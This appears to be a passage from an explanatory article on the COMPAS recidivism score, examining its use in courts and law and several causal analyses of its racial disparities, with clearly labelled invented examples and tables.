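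A precise risk figure for a group may be inaccurate for a particular member. A defendant can belong to many groups with different rearrest rates, just as Janet Birch's doctors disagreed about which patients she resembled. A score of 7 gives the average risk of people who score 7, but a judge may know something about the defendant that the questionnaire left out.

### Use in courts and the law

In 2022, *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* still listed COMPAS among the most widely used risk tools in the United States. Its competitors include the LSI-R and the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people after prison. The First Step Act, a 2018 federal prison reform, also relies on risk assessment. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, an August 2025 review, judges and parole boards have relied increasingly on such scores over the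 past decade.

The same review overstates ProPublica's findings. It attributes lighter sentences and more grants of parole for white reoffenders to the errors in COMPAS, but ProPublica analysed pretrial scores and did not measure sentences or parole decisions.

American law has mostly regulated how judges use the scores rather than the scores' error rates. Chouldechova notes that statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia allow risk scores in sentencing as long as the sentence stays within the usual guidelines. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because its formula was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the score, but held that it must not determine the sentence and that reports containing it must warn judges of its limitations, including doubts about its treatment of minorities.

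The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It classifies other systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk, so their developers must test them for accuracy, examine their data for bias and allow for human oversight. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act does not specify whether error rates (ProPublica's measure) or predictive values (Northpointe's) should be equal across groups, so developers examining their data for bias will still have to choose between them.

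## Causal readings of COMPAS: Fenton and Neil's argument and its tests

Neither ProPublica's error rates nor Northpointe's predictive values explain why Black and white defendants differ. Fenton and Neil offered a causal explanation on 18 January 2018, the day after news sites reported Dressel and Farid's comparison of COMPAS with lay people. Fenton and Neil (2018) argue in *Criminally Incompetent Academic Misinterpretation of Criminal Data* that the accusation of racial bias rests on a misunderstanding of causation and statistics.

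According to the abstract, anyone who picks a factor that correlates with poverty "will inevitably replicate" the disparity, so the algorithm is no more biased against Black people than against white single parents, old people, residents of Beattyville, Kentucky, or women called Amber. The abstract also compares COMPAS with a charity that uses poverty to find homeless people. By its reasoning, anyone who accepts the accusation against COMPAS must also call the charity racist, because the charity would be biased against white people and Indian Americans.

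The article is a five-page online paper that was not refereed by a journal. Queen Mary's repository lists it as an internet publication, and *Bias in AI Algorithms*, a June 2018 post on Fenton and Neil's blog, calls it "our unpublished paper". According to the post, Fenton and Neil had not known of ProPublica's 2016 audit. After a quick look, they thought the audit was more comprehensive than Dressel and Farid's study but suspected it contained the same misunderstandings, and they planned to update the article.

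### How poverty could produce the gap

The following example, which is not Fenton and Neil's and uses invented numbers, shows the argument at its strongest. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 defendants. In group A, 60% are poor, and in group B, 30% are. In both groups, police rearrest 60% of the poor defendants and 30% of the others within two years. A classifier that has no data on group membership flags every poor defendant.

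| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 360 | 180 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 240 | 120 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 120 | 210 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 280 | 490 |
| Base rate | 48% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 46% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 54% |

The classifier treats equally poor people identically, and its flags are equally accurate in both groups. Yet the false positive rate is more than twice as high in A, and the false negative rate is more than twice as high in B. ProPublica found a similar pattern in Broward County. The table would look the same if A were a poor town and B a richer one, so the gap in error rates cannot by itself prove racial discrimination.

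As evidence of racial discrimination, the gap has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose such a gap would appear 90% of the time if COMPAS discriminated by race and, because poverty alone often produces one, 60% of the time if it did not. The ratio would be 1.5, which would raise a 50% probability of discrimination only to 60%.

However, poverty and discrimination can both contribute to the same gap, so weak evidence of discrimination is not evidence against it. Ruling out discrimination because poverty would be enough to explain the gap treats two compatible explanations as rivals, much as in the zero-sum fallacy. Fenton and Neil do rule out discrimination in the abstract, where they call the algorithm "no more" biased against Black people than against women called Amber. To support that claim, they would need to show how much of the gap in Broward County comes from poverty, and the abstract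 gives no figure.

Correlation with poverty is not enough to reproduce the gap either, because a poor group whose members have few arrests will get low scores. Old people, one of Fenton and Neil's examples, probably get lower scores than others. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) reports that defendants over 30 were 20 percentage points less likely than younger ones to score above 5. People over 30 are not necessarily old, but this difference is in the opposite direction to the one for Black defendants.

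The charity is also an imperfect comparison. It measures the problem it wants to relieve and helps the people it selects, whereas COMPAS predicts new arrests as a substitute for new offences, and the people it flags may lose their liberty. The comparison can even support ProPublica's case. If the charity overlooked half of the homeless white people and only a quarter of the homeless Black people, its staff would want to know why, even if nobody had intended the difference.

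The poverty argument also does not affect the main conclusion of Dressel and Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), that COMPAS predicted recidivism no better than lay people. Poverty cannot explain this result, because both sets of predictions were for the same defendants.

### The same records with unequal arrests

Now suppose police catch every reoffender in group A but only three out of four in group B. For the records to stay the same, 80% of the poor defendants in B and 40% of the others must have reoffended.

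| | Group A | Group B, from the records | Group B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor defendants who reoffend | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Other defendants who reoffend | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| All defendants who reoffend | 48% | 39% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 46% | 20% | 13% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 54% | 54% |

Group B now reoffends more often than group A, although it has fewer new arrests. A flagged person has an 80% chance of reoffending in group B and a 60% chance in group A, so a judge who treats all flags alike overstates A's risk relative to B's. The true gap in false positive rates is also wider than the recorded one.

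Every count in the records is the same under both stories, so more records of the same kind would not help to choose between them, just as more data cannot distinguish a chain from a fork. Choosing requires outside knowledge about policing. In measurement terms, reoffending is the true value, a new arrest is the recorded value, and the share of offenders whom police catch is the accuracy of the measurement.

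A week before the COMPAS article, Fenton and Neil announced a short paper called "Is decision-making using historical data alone more dangerous than lawnmowers?", in which they warn against using only historical data to assess risk. By that standard, an account of COMPAS needs a variable for arrest practices as well as one for poverty, but the abstract of the COMPAS article does not mention arrest practices.

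#### How many hidden reoffenders would matter

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) tested how much unequal arrests could change conclusions about the fairness of COMPAS. They call people who reoffend without being caught "hidden recidivists". To simplify the calculation, they assume that police catch every Black reoffender and miss some white ones, though their method also works without this assumption.

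About 296 hidden recidivists among the 2,454 white defendants would make the two groups' true reoffending rates equal, at 51%. The effect on the error rates depends on how many of the 296 COMPAS had flagged. Putting ProPublica's counts into their formulas gives these results:

| | Black defendants, from the records | White defendants, from the records | White defendants, if COMPAS flagged hidden and recorded reoffenders equally often | White defendants, full possible range |
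|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 16% | 4% to 29% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 77% | 59% to 94% |

Even at the most favourable end of each range, white defendants have a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than Black defendants. This matters for the poverty argument because, if unequal base rates fully explained the gaps, they should disappear when the base rates are equal. Here they remain, and they grow for most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists, because COMPAS still flags a much larger share of Black defendants.

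The evidence that COMPAS is calibrated is also fragile. A standard test finds no significant difference between Black and white defendants with the same score (p = 0.49). According to Fogliato and colleagues, 20 hidden recidivists would be enough to reverse this result if they were all white defendants with a score of 8. If the number of hidden recidivists at each score had to stay below about a tenth of the recorded number, 30 would be enough. These are worst cases, in which the researchers placed the hidden recidivists where they would affect the result most.

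The same method can also show that a score that seems biased may not be. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records that seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The score would be calibrated if about 1,000 of the 31,607 white offenders, or 7% of the white reoffenders, were hidden recidivists.

#### What is known about arrests

According to Fogliato and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that police bias plays little part in arrests for violent crime. By contrast, Black people are more than twice as likely as white people to be arrested for using or selling drugs, although surveys find that white people are at least as likely to do so. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reports ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police detect mostly by actively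 looking for them.

Most arrests are for lower-level offences. Unequal arrests are therefore a more serious problem for the COMPAS score that predicts any new offence than for the one that predicts violence. But nobody knows the exact size of the effect. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017), which proposes a way to make predictions independent of race, concedes that the extent of bias in the records of reoffending is unknowable.

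### Analyses that draw the arrows

Several teams have tried to go beyond error rates by drawing a causal diagram of COMPAS or by estimating the effect of race directly.

Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, argue that a dataset is unfair if its causal diagram contains an unfair path from race to the outcome or to the facts that a program uses for prediction. They draw a diagram for COMPAS but estimate nothing from the data. One path runs from race to new arrests through prior arrests, and another through neighbourhood, which the data do not record. They include the second path because, they say, police concentrate patrols and stops on a few areas, where residents are often poor and not white.

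If those paths are unfair, neither ProPublica's test nor Northpointe's can detect the problem. A program that predicted every new arrest correctly would have zero error rates for both groups and perfect calibration, but it would still reproduce any unfairness in whom the police arrest. Chiappa and Isaac conclude that the conflict between the two tests is irrelevant in this case.

They also show why removing race from the inputs does not make a prediction fair. Suppose examiners unfairly take ten marks off every woman's entrance test for a music degree, but mark the final test fairly. A program that predicts final marks from entrance marks alone will underestimate the women's final marks. A program that also uses each student's sex can correct for this. Similarly, if police inflate the arrest counts of Black defendants, a score that leaves out race cannot correct for the inflation.

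The weakness of Fenton and Neil's argument is that it depends on arrows in a causal diagram that they did not test. Chiappa and Isaac say that the difficulties of choosing a reasonable diagram and estimating its probabilities are obstacles to using the framework properly, but that their paper does not cover either difficulty.

#### Matching similar defendants

In *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) compared each Black defendant with white defendants who were similar in other recorded respects. They used 3,373 defendants from ProPublica's data on violent reoffending and tried four matching methods. The odds ratios below are calculated from their estimates.

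| Matching method | Odds of a prediction of reoffending, Black compared with white | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2.1 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbour, close matches only | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| Mahalanobis distance, close matches only | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| Full matching | 1.9 | 0.005 |

Khademi and Honavar call their results strong evidence of racial bias. All four estimates are in the same direction, but only two are statistically significant, and the two methods that required close matches gave much smaller estimates. They speculate that these methods discarded some important defendants. The larger estimates could equally come from comparing defendants who were not similar enough.

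They also calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn the results. For full matching, it would have to make the odds of being Black more than 5.5 times as high for one of two matched defendants as for the other. In the invented example, with equal groups, the odds of belonging to A are 2 to 1 for a poor defendant and 4 to 7 for the others, a ratio of 3.5. If the 5.5 figure is right, poverty of that strength could not explain the result. But the robustness figures deserve little weight, because the paper also reports that the two non-significant estimates were robust to large hidden factors, and a result that is not significant cannot lose its significance.

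If policing inflates the records of Black defendants, matching on prior arrests also compares Black and white defendants who have not behaved in the same way. The comparison then leaves out the part of the disparity that comes from the inflated records.

#### Splitting the gap into paths

Plecko and Bareinboim, in *COMPAS Analysis*, include that part. Their diagram has arrows from race to the defendant's prior record and charge, and from race directly to the outcome. Age and sex are correlated with race, but race does not cause them. They divide the gap between white defendants and all others into three parts, in percentage points:

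| | Total gap | Directly from race | Through prior record and charge | Through age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 8.5 | 1.5 (±1.8) | 4 (±0.8) | 3 (±1.4) |
| Medium or high score | 17 | 5.5 (±1.75) | 7.5 (±1.2) | 3 (±1.5) |
| Medium or high score, among people with no new arrest | 15 | 6.8 (±2) | 5 (±1.3) | 3 (±2) |

(The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

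Race has no significant direct effect on new arrests but does have one on the scores. Plecko and Bareinboim conclude that the predictions are "strongly racially prejudiced" and that there is prima facie evidence of discrimination purely by race.

That conclusion is too strong. COMPAS does not use race as an input, so the "direct" effect must pass through variables missing from the diagram. Poverty could cause group differences in any questionnaire answers that affect the score. Plecko and Bareinboim use data with no measure of income, so they cannot separate an effect of race from an effect of poverty.

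The contrast between arrests and scores does not prove prejudice either. Suppose an analyst studied the invented groups A and B without knowing who was poor. Group membership would seem to have a direct effect of 9 points on new arrests (48% minus 39%) and 30 points on flags (60% minus 30%). The effect on flags is more than three times as large, even though the classifier ignores group membership, because a flag turns a moderate difference in risk into a yes or no. In Broward County the effects were 1.5 and 5.5 points, a similar ratio. With a margin of 1.8 points, the direct effect on arrests could be somewhat larger than 1.5.

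So the decomposition fits the poverty argument as well as it fits discrimination. But it shows that nearly half of the gap in scores runs through prior record and charge, which is where unequal policing would have its effect.

#### A diagram learned from the data

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim used the same ProPublica data but arrived at a very different diagram. They ran a program that looks for variables that are unrelated when others are held constant, and they ruled out impossible arrows, such as one from criminal charge to race. They allowed for hidden common causes wherever these were possible.

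In the resulting diagram, no causal path runs from race to the score. Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to score above 5, and the whole difference comes from unknown factors related to both race and the score, such as where people live. This is close to Fenton and Neil's explanation, with poverty as one possible factor. COMPAS is fair to Black defendants by one common definition of fairness, under which a person's score must not change if only their race were different.

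Rho and colleagues nevertheless consider the path unfair, because COMPAS is an algorithm and nobody has a full list of the factors behind the association. Chiappa and Isaac see no problem with such paths. In their example, an employer hires only on education. If education also influences religious belief, the employer will hire different shares of believers and non-believers.

The main difference between the decomposition and the learned diagram is that the decomposition assumes arrows from race, while the learned diagram has none that lead to the score. Part of the disagreement may also come from the coding. The decomposition compares white defendants with everyone else, while the learned diagram compares Black defendants with everyone else and reduces prior arrests to "two or fewer" and "more than two". Bareinboim co-authored both, so the disagreement does not come from rival schools of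 thought.

Other recent causal diagrams also differ. In *Technical Report* (2026), race, sex and age are separate starting points that influence the criminal record. In *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026), race influences age, and the paper declines to interpret its results as a causal effect of race.

#### Bias against rearrest or against reoffending

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, estimate the effect of race on scores in three ways: by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of defendants, by matching similar defendants, and by using a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides defendants into similar groups. They find that Black defendants receive scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people, and Hispanic defendants 5% to 9% higher.

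Cofone and Khern-am-nuai present weighting and matching as causal methods, and therefore as stronger than a comparison of error rates. But these methods can balance only the variables in the data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that they controlled for socioeconomic status and location, but neither is among the variables from ProPublica's data listed by Plecko and Bareinboim or by Rho and colleagues. If the controls were missing or crude, poverty could still explain part of the 12% to 19%.

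They also argue that models such as COMPAS worsen the bias in their training data. However, they treat ProPublica's file as COMPAS's training data, although it covers people whom COMPAS had already scored.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's better argument answers critics of fairness rules, who say that equalising error rates makes predictions less accurate and so endangers the public. They reply that these critics measure accuracy against rearrest. If police catch a larger share of Black offenders than of white offenders, a rule that predicts rearrest less accurately could predict reoffending more accurately. With the invented groups, when police miss a quarter of B's reoffenders, 40% of B's unflagged defendants reoffend, compared with 30% of A's, so a rule that flagged more people in B would catch more offenders. Whether this happens in Broward County depends on how unequal arrests are there,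 which their methods do not measure.

#### Following defendants over time

Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, assume that race has no direct effect on how soon a person reoffends, given that person's circumstances and risk category. Under this assumption, if the COMPAS category captured everything relevant, Black and white defendants in the same category should be rearrested at the same pace.

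They do so at first, but after about nine months a significant difference appears among defendants whom COMPAS rated low-risk. The difference remains when Han and colleagues compare people with exactly the same COMPAS score on its 1-to-10 scale.

In ProPublica's two-year counts, police rearrested 35% of low-scoring Black defendants and 29% of low-scoring white defendants. If arrests measured reoffending perfectly, COMPAS would be slightly too lenient towards low-scoring Black defendants, the reverse of ProPublica's accusation.

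Han and colleagues suggest unequal access to housing, jobs and social support as possible reasons, and cite research showing that living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood raises reoffending mainly among people otherwise at low risk. That supports Fenton and Neil's view that poverty matters. But heavier policing would produce the same result, because people in closely patrolled areas have more chances to be arrested the longer they are free.

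| Analysis | Groups compared | Arrows from race | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiappa and Isaac | Black and white | To prior arrests, and to new arrests through neighbourhood | No estimate; both standard tests unsuitable |
| Khademi and Honavar | Black and white | Possibly to the score | Odds of being flagged 1.3 to 2.1 times as high |
| Plecko and Bareinboim | White and all others | To prior record, new arrests and the score | 5.5 of 17 points directly from race |
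| Rho and colleagues | Black and all others | None that lead to the score | All 25 points from unknown related factors |
| Cofone and Khern-am-nuai | Black and all others | Possibly to the score | Scores 12% to 19% higher |
| Han and colleagues | Black and white | None directly to reoffending | Low-risk groups diverge after nine months |

None of these analyses includes measures of both each defendant's poverty and the offences that the police missed. Researchers could measure poverty by linking defendants to income records, and estimate missed offences by asking people confidentially what offences they had committed. If the direct effect of race disappeared after adjusting for income, Fenton and Neil's explanation would gain a lot of support. If self-reported offending differed less between groups than arrests do, that would support the unequal-arrest explanation.

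### Scores as Bayesian evidence

In *Algorithmic evidence in U.S criminal sentencing* (2024), the philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh avoids the question of causes and uses Bayes' theorem to ask how much a score should change a judge's mind. A high score raises the probability of a new arrest by 11 percentage points for a Black defendant and 20 for a white one. A low score raises the probability of *no* new arrest by 16.5 points for a Black defendant and 10.6 for a white one.

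She argues that equal treatment requires equally strong evidence, so a judge may use a low score in a Black defendant's favour, but using a high score against one is unfair.

The two groups start from different base rates, and a high score brings both to about 60%, so the increase differs between them. A judge assessing a defendant's risk needs the final probability, which is slightly higher for Black defendants. The increase also differs in the invented example, where a flag adds 12 points in group A and 21 in group B although the classifier ignores group membership. Kawamleh's measure therefore cannot show whether poverty, policing or discrimination produced the gap.

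Her argument is stronger if judges should start with the same probability of reoffending for each race. Suppose a judge starts every defendant at 45%, the rate for all defendants in ProPublica's data. A high score then implies a 57% risk for a Black defendant and 65% for a white one, so the same score should count for less against the Black defendant. This calculation is right if the groups reoffend at the same rate and the difference in arrests comes from policing. If the groups reoffend at different rates, the common starting point will make the judge underestimate one group's risk and overestimate the other's.

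Kawamleh also takes a minimum standard of 70% from Northpointe's rule that an AUC of 0.70 is satisfactory, and applies it to the positive predictive values of 59% and 63%. AUC and positive predictive value are different quantities. A judge may reasonably demand a 70% probability before imposing a harsher sentence, but the rule about AUC does not justify that figure.

### Does an effect through poverty count as unfair?

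People who accept Fenton and Neil's diagram, in which race is related to poverty and poverty leads to arrest, could still disagree about whether the resulting disparity is unfair, because the question "would this defendant have been flagged if he were white?" can mean two things.

In the invented example, a poor person in group A would still be flagged if his race changed but his poverty did not, because the classifier flags every poor person. By this test the classifier is fair. If his poverty could change along with his race, he might not be flagged. Suppose that belonging to group A raises the poverty rate from 30% to 60%. Then about half of the 600 people flagged in A would not have been poor, or flagged, if they had been members of B.

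Researchers also disagree about what it means to change somebody's race. Plecko and Bareinboim, like Han and colleagues, apply the idea to *perceived* race. Changing how the police perceive a man's race at arrest could change how they treat him, but not the neighbourhood he grew up in. A study of perceived race at arrest will therefore miss much of what happened earlier in his life.

In their abstract, Fenton and Neil assume the first meaning and treat a disparity that runs through poverty as no evidence of racial bias. That is reasonable if "bias" means that COMPAS scores two people differently when they differ only in race. Chiappa and Isaac use college admissions to show why others use a wider meaning. A college may treat every applicant fairly and still admit women at a lower rate because they apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. If society discouraged those women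 from applying elsewhere, it may still have treated them unfairly.

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race, from disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than another. An organisation can defend such a rule as a business necessity. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) imagines a Broward County court that accepts differences due to age and sex as necessary but rejects those that come directly from race or through the criminal record. Under that ruling, the COMPAS predictions would show both disparate treatment and disparate impact. A court that also accepted the criminal record would find only disparate treatment. The paper calls its choice of what to accept arbitrary. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) adds that a single figure for several factors is too crude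 when a court accepts some of them and not others.

If the diagram is right, a causal network can estimate how much of a disparity runs through each path, but it cannot determine which paths a court should accept. Chouldechova makes the same point about the statistical measures when she calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

The main reason to accept the path through poverty is that ignoring it makes the forecast worse. In the invented example, poverty is the only fact that distinguishes defendants, so a court that ignored it would have to treat them all alike, and would release more people who go on to reoffend or detain more who do not. The main reason to reject the path is that defendants do not choose to be born poor, and 240 of the 600 poor people in group A would be detained because the other 360 reoffend, though they themselves do not.

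The best response to a flag also depends on why police arrest poor defendants more often. If poverty itself causes the extra arrests, removing it would cut the rearrest rate to 30% in both groups, preventing 180 new arrests per 1,000 people in A and 90 in B. Giving flagged defendants money or housing would then address the cause. If poor defendants are arrested more often only because they tend to live in the neighbourhoods where police make the most arrests, the same help would prevent few arrests, and changing patrols would prevent more.
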